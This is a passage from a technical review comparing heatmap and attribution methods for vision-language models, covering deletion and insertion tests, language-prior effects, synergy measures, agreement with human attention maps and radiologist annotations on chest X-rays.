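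For a given image, TAM's raw map for "yellow" is the same whatever the question was and wherever the word appears in the answer. If a model calls a banana yellow purely from its language prior, the banana patches may still match "yellow", and the map will then mark them. The subtraction depends on the text, but it doesn't test whether the model used the patches. TAM is therefore better at showing where the image matches a word than at faithfully explaining why the model wrote it.

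*Explaining Multimodal LLMs via Intra-Modal Token Interactions* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes both steps. For the image, they run the model on copies at 50%, 75% and 100% of the original size and average the maps, so that a patch covers more of an object in some copies than in others. For the text, they compare the model's 50 most likely next tokens at each earlier position with those at the current one. The more the two rankings differ, the more of the earlier word's map they subtract. With this comparison, they can detect that words such as "traffic" and "light" are related even when the raw score for one is low at the other's position.

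The table shows results for Qwen2-VL 2B on MS COCO captions. Object overlap compares the maps for object words with the objects' outlines. The function-word score is higher when the maps for punctuation and words such as "of" stay blank. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two scores.

| Method | Object overlap | Function-word score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 8.2 | 92.9 | 15.1 |
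| Grad-CAM | 21.2 | 51.9 | 30.1 |
| TAM | 27.4 | 68.4 | 39.1 |
| Multiple scales and ranking | 29.4 | 91.6 | 44.5 |

Most of the improvement over TAM on this model comes from blanker maps for function words. On InternVL2.5 8B, object overlap improves much more, from 20.0 to 32.2. Across seven models, the combined score on these captions rises by 5 to 15 points. Liang, Chen and colleagues describe their maps as more faithful, but all these tests measure plausibility. The function-word score also depends on the assumption that function words shouldn't have a visual map, which later evidence from WISH calls into question.

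### What TAM marks in descriptions of paintings

Fanelli and colleagues used TAM to compare types of words. They asked Qwen2-VL 2B to describe the content and style of the 1,000 most-viewed paintings on WikiArt. A second language model sorted 12,878 words and phrases from the descriptions into five types. Entropy measures how evenly a map is spread, where 1 means perfectly even.

| Type of phrase | Example | Entropy | Share of map in its hottest 10% of cells |
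|---|---|---|---|
| Visible object | "woman" | 0.953 | 30.3% |
| Named figure | "Madonna" | 0.949 | 31.2% |
| Style | "loose brushwork" | 0.965 | 26.4% |
| Mood | "serene" | 0.968 | 25.9% |
| Title, artist or date | "1642" | 0.960 | 28.2% |

Words for objects and figures have more concentrated maps than words for style and mood. Averaging the token maps of a longer phrase makes the result more diffuse, but the same order appears among single-token phrases, so phrase length doesn't explain the difference. The differences are small, and even the map for "woman" is usually far from a tight outline. On a grid of 1,000 cells, an entropy of 0.953 corresponds to an even spread over about 720 cells, and 0.968 to about 800.

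A diffuse map for "serene" may mean that the model judged the mood from the whole canvas, or that no patch matched the word and the map is mostly noise. Covering parts of the painting could distinguish these explanations, but Fanelli and colleagues compared the maps only with one another and with the outlines from SAM 3, a model that outlines whatever a phrase names. TAM's regions overlapped with SAM 3's outlines by an average of 23% for objects and 19% for named figures. These averages exclude the many phrases for which SAM 3 found nothing.

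The maps were also of little use for catching errors. When the model named an artist, it was right about 82% of the time, compared with 28% for titles. Neither the spread nor the strength of a map distinguished right names from wrong ones. The share of evidence that came from the image rather than the text was slightly higher when the model named the correct artist (0.93, compared with 0.85), but the difference disappeared once Fanelli and colleagues adjusted for each painting's average.

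### DEX-AR: filtering heads and words

DEX-AR leaves out the attention weights and uses only their gradients, so a sink earns nothing merely by receiving attention. At each layer, Bousselham and colleagues apply the logit lens to the last token's vector, which gives a provisional score for the written word. They then compute the gradient of that score with respect to the layer's attention weights. A head's weight depends on its largest gradient for an image token and its largest for a text token:

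$$w = \max\big(0,\; \max_{j \in \text{image}} G_j - \max_{j \in \text{text}} G_j\big)$$

A head with maxima of 2.0 for the image and 0.5 for the text gets a weight of 1.5, while a head with those values reversed gets 0. Using the maximum instead of the average keeps a large area such as the sky from outweighing a small object such as a tennis ball. Each word's map is the weighted sum of the gradient maps over all heads and layers. A similar comparison across the whole model gives each word a weight, and the answer's map is the weighted sum of the word maps.

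Bousselham and colleagues tested the word weights on constructed answers with known filler words, such as "I see a dog as well as a chair". On LLaVA-1.5, the signal-to-noise score for content words over filler was 9 without filters, 17 with the head filter, 89 with the word filter and 96 with both.

Their main test covers the highest-ranked pixels with the dataset's average colour and measures perplexity, which rises as the model gives the answer's tokens lower probabilities. They divide this by the perplexity on the intact image and compute the area under the curve from 0% to 90% covered. Higher scores are better, whereas lower was better for the deletion scores so far. On ImageNet, DEX-AR scores 2.31 with LLaVA-1.5, 2.71 with PaliGemma and 18.10 with BakLLaVA, compared with 2.17, 1.86 and 13.50 for the best alternative on each model.

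If covering pixels had no effect, the ratio would stay at 1 and the area would be 0.9. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, every method scores between 0.88 and 0.93 with LLaVA-1.5. Covering the supposedly important regions therefore made almost no difference on average, and the test can hardly distinguish the methods. The scored text is the correct label or annotated answer, which may differ from what the model would have written.

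DEX-AR takes 0.71 seconds per image on LLaVA-1.5, compared with 0.45 for raw attention, 6.2 for T-MM and 15.3 for IIA.

### WISH: choosing heads for each word

Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, rank heads by how much the word's score would fall if the head could no longer draw on the image patches that help it. In the dog example, the head's attention-weighted average gradient is $\bar G$ = 0.71. Only the dog patch has a gradient above that average. Blocking it would raise the other two weights from 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.86 and 0.14, because they must again add up to 1. The weighted average would then be 0.16, a drop of 0.55. In general, the head's score is

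$$s = \frac{\sum_{j\in R^+} A_j (G_j - \bar G)}{1 - \sum_{j\in R^+} A_j}$$

where $A_j$ is the attention to token $j$ and $R^+$ is the set of visual tokens whose gradients exceed $\bar G$. This avoids a separate run for every head, and its ranking of heads is almost identical to the one that actual blocking gives.

WISH keeps the heads before the point where the sorted scores level off. For the word "sheep" in one of LLaVA-1.5's captions, that was 71 of the 1,024 heads. WISH then smooths the selected heads' gradient maps and combines them with a weighted median.

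Wahba and colleagues tested WISH's choice of heads by blocking them from the whole image. On COCO captions, the average log probability of object words fell by 0.53 to 1.75 across six models, equivalent to a typical word losing 41% to 83% of its probability. Blocking the same number of random heads changed the log probability by at most 0.04. Blocking heads chosen with DEX-AR's weights had about two thirds of WISH's effect, and blocking heads chosen by how strongly they attended to the image, or to the object's outline, had at most 37% of it. This is some of the clearest evidence against relying on raw attention, because the heads that attend most to the image are often not the ones that matter most for the word.

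WISH's heatmaps also do well when researchers edit the image, beating both TAM and DEX-AR in 40 of 48 comparisons across six models and four datasets. The scores below measure the loss in average log probability, so a good map has a high deletion score and a low insertion score. Each cell gives the deletion score, then the insertion score.

| Method | Qwen3-VL 8B, ImageNet | Qwen3-VL 8B, VQAv2 | LLaVA-1.5, ImageNet | LLaVA-1.5, VQAv2 |
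|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.18 / 1.88 | 0.80 / 0.53 | 0.67 / 0.24 | 0.44 / 0.07 |
| DEX-AR | 0.68 / 1.31 | 0.79 / 0.55 | 0.71 / 0.20 | 0.42 / 0.09 |
| TAM | 0.62 / 0.71 | 0.67 / 0.45 | 0.73 / 0.14 | 0.42 / 0.14 |
| WISH | 1.03 / 0.56 | 0.92 / 0.40 | 0.75 / 0.16 | 0.49 / 0.05 |

A random map would again score about the same on both tests, but not exactly, because the deletion test uses a flat colour and the insertion test uses a blurred image. On ImageNet with Qwen3-VL, raw attention loses only 0.18 when its top regions are deleted and still loses 1.88 as they are restored, so it is probably much worse than random. DEX-AR also fails this check, and only WISH clearly passes. On VQAv2 with the same model, all four methods pass.

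Wahba and colleagues also found that maps for function words can mark an object before the model names it. In a caption about a woman leading a horse, the map for the "a" before "horse" already covers the horse. Across six models, covering the region marked for such a word lowered the probability of the following noun more than covering the regions marked for other function words did. It also lowered the probability of the function word itself. These results make sense if the model has partly selected the object before it writes "a" or "three". A blank map for a function word, which gets a better function-word score, can therefore sometimes be less faithful than one that marks the upcoming object.

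### Can an attention map pass a deletion test?

Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026), in *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*, combine attention across all heads and layers to show where a model looks in charts. They report validating the maps' causal faithfulness with a deletion metric. An earlier chart study, *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025), multiplied attention by its positive gradient before adding up the layers. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops*, also combine attention with gradients, because they consider attention alone unreliable for distinguishing hallucinated from correct output.

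The other deletion and insertion results for attention are mixed, partly because the tests differ so much. *Seeing It or Not?* (2025), a paper on reducing hallucinations, includes a very small test of this kind.

| Study | Attention map | What the researchers measured | Result for attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen | Average over layers | Likelihood of the model's own answer | Better than Grad-CAM on deletion, well behind GLIMPSE |
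| Bousselham and colleagues | Average over heads, summed over layers | Perplexity of the correct label | Second of eight methods on ImageNet with LLaVA-1.5 |
| Wahba and colleagues | One map per word | Log probability of a label, answer or caption word | Beats TAM on VQAv2 deletion for five of six models |
| *AnswerMap* | Heads chosen for each image, without calibration | Whether a correct answer changes | No better than random |
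| *Seeing It or Not?* | One late layer | Insertion curves for 8 samples | Better than Grad-CAM on the vision encoder |

Passing such a test can mean beating a random map, beating another method or merely lowering the model's confidence. Beating Grad-CAM is a low standard, since Grad-CAM did worse than chance on LLaVA-1.5 in Xing and colleagues' tests. Reducing the model's confidence is an even weaker standard, because covering enough of any image will do that.

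A chart is mostly blank, so a map that highlighted ink rather than empty paper would beat a random map on deletion, even if it were the same for every question. A stricter control would cover equally large areas of ink elsewhere in the chart. Another would use the attention map from a different question about the same chart, to show whether the map depends on the answer or only on the layout.

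## How language priors distort deletion and insertion tests

Deletion and insertion tests of LVLM heatmaps usually change the image but not the question. Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) argue in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* that this makes the scores unreliable, because a model that can answer from its language prior may keep its answer however the image changes.

### When the question is enough

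The argument starts from an extreme case in which the image alone and the text alone each support the answer with a probability of 1.0. The deletion curve stays at 1.0 even when the right region is removed, so a perfect map gets the worst possible score. The insertion curve starts at 1.0, with the image fully blurred, and stays there, so even a random map gets a perfect score.

Their real example is the question "Is there a tennis racket?" They used a human-drawn box around the racket as the heatmap, and removing that region first hardly lowered the model's confidence.

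The racket example is less clear than the extreme case. A box drawn by people is a plausible map, but if the model said yes out of habit, the box isn't faithful and deserves its poor deletion score. The model may also have inferred the racket from the rest of the picture. The end of the deletion curve helps to separate these explanations. If confidence is still high once the whole image is blurred, the text is probably responsible. If confidence falls only towards the end, the model was using something else in the picture. This check is imperfect because the blur that Ky and colleagues use keeps the overall colours, which could still suggest a tennis court.

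In the extreme case, where the text alone makes the answer certain, every map scores 1.0 on both tests, so the question is no use for comparing them. Partial redundancy is the bigger problem in practice. Suppose the text alone gives an answer a probability of 0.70 and the image raises it to 0.90. A near-perfect map then has a deletion score of about 0.70 and a random one about 0.80, a difference that noise can easily hide. Filtering out image-independent questions, as Xing and colleagues do, removes the extreme case but not all of the partial ones.

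### Do the rankings contradict each other?

Ky and colleagues ranked eight heatmap methods and a random map twice, once by editing the image and once by replacing words in the question with padding tokens. They scored each method by subtracting its deletion area from its insertion area, a difference that should be about zero for a random map. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

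Over all the data, tau was −0.06, meaning the two rankings agreed on the order of 17 of the 36 pairs of methods and disagreed on 19. Tau was 0.22 on RePOPE and 0.50 on MMStar, but with only nine methods, even 0.50 could be due to chance (p = 0.08). One large disagreement was over Attention Rollout on CV-Bench. Averaged over the three models, it ranked second of nine when the image changed and seventh, below the random map, when the text changed.

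The contradiction between the two rankings is weaker evidence against the tests than it looks. A method could be good at finding the right patches and bad at finding the right words, or the reverse, so the rankings could contradict each other even if both tests worked perfectly.

Some of the underlying scores are also odd. On Qwen2.5-VL, every method's image score lies between −0.005 and 0.008 on all three datasets, so none is clearly better than the random map. Redundancy could cause this, but so could a mismatch between the maps and the model's patch order. On RePOPE with LLaVA-1.5, the random map scores −0.63 for text instead of zero. RePOPE's questions share much of their wording, so a fixed random seed may have caused this by removing the words in nearly the same order every time.

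Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a partial check in *Tracing the Evidence*. They tested eight methods on Qwen3-VL 8B, including their own, VTRACE. One test removed only image tokens, and the other removed image and text tokens ranked together. On MMStar, insertion minus deletion puts the methods in almost the same order in both tests, with only 3 of the 28 pairs swapping places. Some agreement is expected because the combined ranking includes the image tokens. Still, image-only scores can evidently separate methods on MMStar, where Ky and colleagues found little separation for a smaller Qwen model.

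### Measuring what image and text do together

Ky and colleagues propose a measure of synergy, meaning the part of the model's confidence that depends on having the image and the text at the same time. At each step they remove the highest-ranked share of patches, of words, and of both:

$$\mathrm{syn}_{\mathrm{del}} = f(\text{both removed}) - f(\text{image part removed}) - f(\text{text part removed}) + f(\text{nothing removed})$$

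If the effects of the two removals are additive, the result is zero. A matching formula for insertion starts with a blurred image and masked text, then restores the top-ranked parts. The final score averages the areas under the two curves.

The table applies the deletion formula to four invented cases. In the first three, the map correctly marks the evidence that matters.

| Case | Both removed | Image part removed | Text part removed | Nothing removed | Synergy |
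|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model needs both | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Either is enough | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | −0.60 |
| Only the text matters | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| The map marks nothing relevant | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The measure therefore still penalizes a faithful map of a redundant case, and more heavily than before. When either input is enough, the faithful map scores −0.60 and the useless map scores 0, whereas plain deletion gives the faithful map a slightly better score, 0.85 against 0.90. A pure language prior is less of a problem because the formula gives it zero. Pure language priors are probably more common than redundant cases in question answering, because an image without its question rarely determines the answer.

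A low score may mean that the heatmap missed the evidence, or that it highlighted evidence the text duplicates. The formula can still be valid as a measure of synergy.

When evidence is redundant, the first term of the formula is more useful on its own. Removing both parts lowers confidence to 0.20 if the map is right and leaves it at 0.90 if the map is useless. Yuan, Wang and colleagues' combined test works this way.

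VTRACE also has a way of dividing credit between the image and the text when they overlap. It replaces all the image tokens, all the prompt's text tokens, or both with padding, and records the resulting drops in log probability as $D_I$, $D_T$ and $D_{IT}$. The image's share is its Shapley value, which averages the effect of removing the image while the text is present and after it has gone:

$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(D_I + D_{IT} - D_T\big)$$

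If the "either is enough" row described removing the whole image and the whole text, $D_I$ and $D_T$ would each be 0.06 and $D_{IT}$ would be 1.50. Image and text would get 0.75 each, although removing the image alone has almost no effect. VTRACE uses these shares to put patches and words on one scale. They don't affect the order of the patches, so they can't improve the image heatmap.

### What the synergy benchmark ranks

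Ky and colleagues scored the methods on LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5, which have 2 to 7 billion parameters, although their appendix lists an InternVL2 checkpoint for InternVL3.5. They used the full RePOPE, CV-Bench and MMStar datasets, chosen because they limit how much a model can answer from text. They then used a statistical model to estimate each method's advantage over the random map, adjusting for differences between models, datasets and questions. AttnLRP, which performed best overall, passes relevance backwards from the output through the layers, using special rules for attention.

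| Method | CV-Bench | MMStar | RePOPE | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.030 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.034 | 0.037 | 0.022 | 0.028 |
| Grad×Rollout | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.026 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.023 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.017 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.015 | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.011 | 0.008 |
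| TAM | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.002 | 0.008 |

The advantages are small, though statistically clear because the datasets contain thousands of questions. The scores are in units of probability, so AttnLRP's lead over the random map, which averages 0.073, is about 3 percentage points.

To validate their measure, Ky and colleagues compared it with the Shapley interaction index on 200 image–question pairs and found a rank correlation of 0.92. The index averages the same four-term formula over many combinations of visible and hidden background. Their measure uses only two combinations, one with everything else visible and one with everything else hidden, so it takes 11 seconds per pair instead of 281.

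The comparison index is "exact" only for a simplified problem with eight groups, formed by merging around 2,000 patches and words. One group held the top-ranked patches, another held the top-ranked words, and the other six each held a mixture of the rest. The correlation is good evidence that two backgrounds can stand in for many, but weaker evidence about interactions between individual patches and words. It is not evidence about whether synergy is the right thing to reward.

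AttnLRP's lead may also come more from how it ranks words than from its heatmaps. On Qwen2.5-VL, its image-only scores are −0.001, −0.002 and −0.001 on the three datasets, yet it beats the random map on synergy in all three. Ky and colleagues had to leave out a recommended noise-reducing rule for the vision layers because it made the calculation break down, and they say the resulting heatmaps often lack sharp detail. This table isn't a good reason to choose AttnLRP for a user who only wants to know where the model looked.

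They attribute the poor results of TAM and LLaVA-CAM, both designed for vision-language models, to a tendency to highlight conspicuous objects. For a question about how many scarves are in a picture, both methods' heatmaps highlight a bright red mat on the ground. They also suggest that image-only tests make these methods look better than they are, but their own tables offer little support for this. Of the two methods' 18 image-only scores across three models and three datasets, 10 are negative.

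Ky and colleagues excluded image-only methods from the benchmark because its measure requires a ranking of words as well as patches. The excluded methods include the LVLM version of iGOS++ and EAGLE, which search directly over regions of the image. One way to include them would be to pair every image map with the same ranking of words. The benchmark also tests only "yes", "no" and single-letter answers, so its results may not carry over to free-form text.

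### Why T-MM's rank changes between studies

T-MM appears in several comparisons, and its position ranges from first to last.

| Study | Model | Test | T-MM's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Deletion and insertion, four datasets | Last of 4 |
| Xing and colleagues | LLaVA-OneVision 7B | Insertion, four datasets | Second of 4 |
| Shen, all layers | Qwen2.5-VL 32B | Insertion, first 5% / first 30% | Third / fifth of 6 |
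| Shen, last 12 layers | Qwen2.5-VL 32B | Insertion, first 5% / first 30% | Fifth / second of 6 |
| *AnswerMap*, all layers | Qwen3-VL 4B | Changed answers on TextVQA | Third of 7 |
| Ky and colleagues | Three models | Synergy on CV-Bench and MMStar / RePOPE | First / sixth of 8 |

Different versions of the method could explain part of the variation. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) introduced T-MM in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. Their earlier method multiplies the gradient by a relevance value instead of the attention weight, which requires an extra backward calculation through the network. All four studies in the table cite the later paper, so none appears to have used the earlier method by mistake. However, Ky and colleagues call their version Grad×Rollout, and they don't specify in their implementation notes whether it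 normalizes each layer as ordinary rollout does, so its results are only a rough guide to T-MM.

The same formula can be used to compute a heatmap in different ways. Chefer and colleagues tested models such as VisualBERT, which has a special classification token that collects information from the whole input. They read the heatmap from that token's row of the relevance matrix. LVLMs have no such token. Shen averages the maps of all the words in the answer, Ky and colleagues explain a single answer token, and *AnswerMap* runs T-MM without the written answer.

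The choice of layers also matters, but using fewer layers doesn't always help. Shen found that keeping only the last 12 layers helped on a 32-billion-parameter model. In the pointing test on a much smaller model, *AnswerMap* reports an AUC for T-MM of 0.656 with all layers and 0.420, below chance, with only the last block. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the last 12 layers may include useful ones that the last block alone leaves out.

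Shen's results also depend on how much of the image the test restores. On insertion, the 12-layer version does worse than the full one with 5% of the patches restored but much better with 30%. It seems to rank some unhelpful patches at the very top and better ones just below.

The sharpest disagreement concerns LLaVA-1.5 on MMStar and CV-Bench. Xing and colleagues report that T-MM's insertion score minus its deletion score is −0.59 on MMStar and −0.41 on CV-Bench, well below Grad-CAM's −0.32 and −0.06. Ky and colleagues instead find Grad×Rollout ahead of Grad-CAM, with 0.11 and 0.03 against 0.01 and −0.02. Xing and colleagues filtered the questions, removed the answer choices and scored the crucial tokens of free-form replies, whereas Ky and colleagues kept every question and scored one letter. Neither study changed these settings one at a time, so we can't tell which of them reversed the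 order.

### Why scores from different papers don't belong in one table

Papers that report "confidence" often calculate it differently, so the same model output can get different scores. Suppose an answer has four tokens, and after an edit their probabilities are 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.10. The average, which Chen and colleagues use, is 0.77. The geometric mean, which Yuan, Wang and colleagues use, is 0.56, and the product, which Ky and colleagues use, is 0.10.

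Rescaling can even reverse the ranking of two maps. In this invented example, the model's confidence with the full image is 0.90 for each of two questions. Blurring the image lowers it to 0.80 for one question and 0.10 for the other. Lower deletion scores are better.

| Map and scoring | Blurred confidence 0.80 | Blurred confidence 0.10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, raw | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
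| B, raw | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| A, rescaled | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| B, rescaled | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.59 |

B scores better before rescaling, and A scores better after it. Rescaling multiplies the differences between maps by 10 for the first question but by only 1.25 for the second, so the first question has the most influence even though it depends least on the image.

Comparing scores from different papers can therefore mislead. When Chen and colleagues tested both EAGLE and optimized masks, EAGLE did better. Yet for LLaVA-1.5 on MMVP, their deletion score of 0.747 for EAGLE looks far worse than the 0.366 that Xing and colleagues report for optimized masks.

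Even papers with very similar tests differ too much for their results to be combined. Shen and *Saliency-R1* use the same cut-offs and the same kind of rescaling, but a score of zero means the model is as confident as it is with a blurred image in one paper and with a blank image in the other. They also test models of different sizes (32 billion and 3 billion parameters) on images from different datasets.

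A safer way to combine studies is to compare methods only within each study and then check whether the same method consistently scores best. It would help if every paper reported scores for a random map and the raw confidence on the fully blurred image. The random map's scores would show whether a method does better than chance, and the blurred-image confidence would show how much the image could have affected the model's confidence in its answer.

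## Comparing heatmaps with human attention and expert annotations

Researchers can compare a heatmap with regions that people have marked instead of editing the image. This avoids the problems with baselines and scoring, but it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Agreement with people is good evidence of faithfulness only if other evidence shows that the model relied on the marked region.

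### How people marked the images in VQA-HAT

*Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) introduced VQA-HAT, a dataset of human attention maps for questions about photographs. Online workers saw a blurred photograph with a question and its correct answer. They used the mouse to sharpen as few regions as possible while still letting someone else answer the question from the result. The study didn't track eye movements. The dataset has maps for 58,475 training and 1,374 validation question-image pairs.

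A second group of people then answered the questions using the partly sharpened images. They were right 78.7% of the time, compared with 80.0% for the original photographs. Accuracy was 75.2% when the workers who sharpened the images didn't know the answer. Those workers sometimes stopped too early. For example, when asked how many players were visible, a worker might sharpen two and miss the third.

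Collecting VQA-HAT maps is close to running an insertion test on people. Each map marks a region that is roughly sufficient for a person to answer the question, but that region may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a model. The map also corresponds to the correct answer, so when a model answers wrongly, a faithful heatmap may have to differ from the human one.

### Three ways to score agreement

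Rank correlation sorts the cells of each map by value and compares the two orders. Like Kendall's tau, it runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for unrelated orders. Soft intersection over union (IoU) measures overlap, usually by summing the smaller of the two values in each cell and dividing by the sum of the larger values. Normalized scanpath saliency (NSS) measures how many standard deviations the heatmap is above its mean where people marked most strongly. Shen's ablation of GLIMPSE uses this score, with the top 5% as the most strongly marked area.

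These measures can disagree even on a tiny map. In this invented example, NSS uses only cell 1.

| Map | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Rank correlation | Soft IoU | NSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | | | |
| Heatmap A | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.26 |
| Heatmap B | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 1.26 |

Heatmap A ranks image locations in the same order as the human map, but its soft IoU is low because its values are ten times smaller. A low soft IoU is therefore weak evidence that two maps disagree unless they use the same scale.

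Rank correlation also needs reference points. Das and colleagues computed these on a 14 by 14 grid:

| Compared with the human map | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Another person's map | 0.623 |
| Predicted eye fixations, ignoring the question | 0.497 |
| A bright spot in the centre of the image | 0.458 |
| Best attention map from a 2016 question-answering model | 0.264 |
| Random map | 0.000 |

The central spot matches the human maps so well because people tend to photograph, and ask about, things in the middle of the picture. When Das and colleagues removed every human map that correlated positively with the spot, the correlation with the remaining maps fell to −0.063 for predicted eye fixations and 0.114 for the best 2016 model. The model's map therefore contained some information about the question, but the raw correlation of 0.26 doesn't reliably show how much.

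### The dispute over whether LVLMs look where people do

Xing and colleagues found negative correlations between their optimized masks and the human attention maps in VQA-HAT for both models they tested. They concluded that LVLMs can focus on very different regions from people, and saw no reason why a model's focus should match human attention. Using GLIMPSE, Shen found a positive correlation and argued that LVLMs had been "viewed through the wrong lens".

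| Study | Model | Heatmap method | Rank correlation | NSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | Optimized mask | −0.201 | – |
| Xing and colleagues | LLaVA-OneVision | Optimized mask | −0.195 | – |
| Shen | Qwen2.5-VL 32B | T-MM, all layers | −0.153 | −0.205 |
| Shen | Qwen2.5-VL 32B | Attention Rollout | −0.010 | −0.082 |
| Shen | Qwen2.5-VL 32B | Raw attention | 0.015 | 0.485 |
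| Shen | Qwen2.5-VL 32B | Grad-CAM | 0.020 | 0.267 |
| Shen | Qwen2.5-VL 32B | T-MM, last 12 layers | 0.171 | 0.591 |
| Shen | Qwen2.5-VL 32B | GLIMPSE | 0.250 | 1.014 |

The two studies differ in the model, the method and probably the images. Shen used only open-ended questions with maps from at least three people, and averaged the maps. Comparing the papers therefore can't isolate the effect of the method, as Shen partly acknowledges.

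Shen's rows share one model and one set of images, so they show the effect of changing only the method. The correlation ranges from −0.153 to 0.250 across methods, a difference of 0.40, which is almost as large as the 0.45 difference between the two papers. Removing only GLIMPSE's preference for later layers lowers its correlation from 0.250 to −0.167. Shen is therefore right that a negative correlation from a single method is weak evidence that a model looks somewhere other than where people do.

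Shen's explanation for the negative result, that the objective rewards sparse masks, is less convincing. Suppose a sparse map marks exactly the tenth of the image that people ranked highest and orders the other cells at random. Its expected rank correlation is only about 3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27. If it marks a random tenth instead, the expected value is 0. Sparsity can therefore keep the correlation low even when the map agrees with people, but it doesn't make the correlation negative by itself. A negative correlation requires a map that systematically gives low ranks to the places people marked. A map that is brighter near the borders would do this for almost any question, since human maps favour the centre. Neither study checks for this border bias.

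The evidence doesn't show that LVLMs look where people look, either. GLIMPSE's score of 0.250 is about the same as the 2016 models' and well below the 0.458 for a spot in the centre, although the comparison is rough because the questions were selected differently. Shen also reports the settings that scored best, so GLIMPSE's agreement with people is partly a result of tuning. Running GLIMPSE and the optimized masks on the same model and images, with a central spot as a control, would settle most of the dispute.

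### Human maps as explanations

The better argument for Shen's side comes from the deletion and insertion tests, where human maps beat GLIMPSE. Those tests also rank the automatic methods in nearly the same order as agreement with people does. With 30% of the patches restored, the insertion scores and the rank correlations put 14 of the 15 pairs of methods in the same order. For deletion, the number is 13. At least for Qwen2.5-VL 32B on these questions, maps that resemble human ones tend to be more faithful.

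This implies that, on average, the model's answers depend on the regions people consider sufficient.

Human maps aren't necessarily the best possible explanation. Over the first 30% of patches restored, the model's average confidence is only halfway between its confidence on the blurred image and on the full image. A search that optimizes for the test directly, such as EAGLE, might do better, but Shen didn't include one. Averages are also a poor guide to individual answers. When asked what type of court a photograph showed, the model correctly answered clay. People had marked the player, while GLIMPSE highlighted the orange surface and the lines. In another case, people marked the body of a boat, while GLIMPSE highlighted the oars and the splash, which are more useful for judging which way the boat is going. It would probably be a mistake to penalize these heatmaps for differing from the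 human ones.

### Choosing three patches

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues published human annotations for 891 images from the POPE benchmark with their July 2025 paper, *Patchwise Cooperative Game-based Interpretability Method for Large Vision-language Models*. They divided each image into 12 by 12 patches and asked people to pick the three that had most affected their own response. Sixty people with a background in computer science or statistics made 6,000 annotations, and a vote decided the final three patches for each image.

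The score is a distance rather than a correlation. TID1 is the distance, in patch widths, from the heatmap's highest patch to the nearest of the three human patches. TID3 is the smallest distance between any of the heatmap's top three patches and any of the human ones. TID3 is lenient because a heatmap gets a perfect 0 if one of its top three patches matches a human patch, even if the other two are in opposite corners of the picture.

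Zhu and colleagues' own heatmap method hides 1,000 random sets of patches and trains a small network to predict how the probability of the LVLM's answer changes. They use that network to estimate each patch's Shapley value, its average effect over many combinations of visible patches. On LLaVA-1.5 7B, TID1 was 0.905 for this method and 3.642 for LVLM-Interpret, an earlier tool for visualizing a model's attention. A random patch is on average about 4.6 patch widths from the centre of the grid, so LVLM-Interpret was probably only a little better than chance.

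This result bears on the dispute over VQA-HAT. Xing and colleagues found a negative correlation for LLaVA-1.5, among other models, and Zhu and colleagues' method also works by editing the image, so neither the model nor the use of edits rules out close agreement with people. But the task is easier here, because the question names the object and annotators could skip images where it was absent or covered too many patches. TID1 also uses only the peak of the map, whereas rank correlation uses every cell. This difference matters in Shen's table, where raw attention has an NSS of 0.485, meaning that it tends to be high where people looked, even though its overall ranking is almost unrelated to theirs.

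Some mismatches between the method's heatmaps and human judgments are informative. When LLaVA-1.5 missed a remote control in a woman's hand, the heatmap highlighted her wrist instead. When the model reported a car that wasn't there, the heatmap highlighted a truck. Zhu and colleagues call these failure cases, but the method may be working as intended when its heatmaps expose such mistakes.

### Medical heatmaps and radiologists' marks

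In medicine, annotations come from experts, and a misleading heatmap can do more harm. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested heatmaps for chest X-rays in three ways. They mainly studied MedGemma 4B, a medical LVLM, in its original form and in two fine-tuned versions. They also tested LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL 8B.

Researchers measured how much of the box drawn by radiologists the strongest tenth of the attention map covered in 637 X-rays from the PadChest dataset, then compared this with its coverage of boxes in the wrong place. For the original MedGemma, coverage was 0.037 for the true box, 0.042 for a shifted one and 0.052 for a random one far away. Without these controls, any overlap with the true box might have looked like success.

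The next test used detailed outlines instead of boxes, on 643 samples from CheXlocalize. The best LVLM heatmap had 21.4% of its total value inside the radiologist's outline. Sadanandan and Behzadan contrast the LVLM results with those of two ordinary X-ray classifiers, whose maps clearly beat shuffled maps. The contrast is weaker than this suggests, because some LVLM maps did at least as well as the map for one of the classifiers, a DenseNet, which had 20.9% of its value inside the outline. The highest point of the DenseNet's map fell inside the outline 12.5 percentage points more often than for shuffled maps, compared with 17.1 points for one MedGemma version with gradient-weighted attention.

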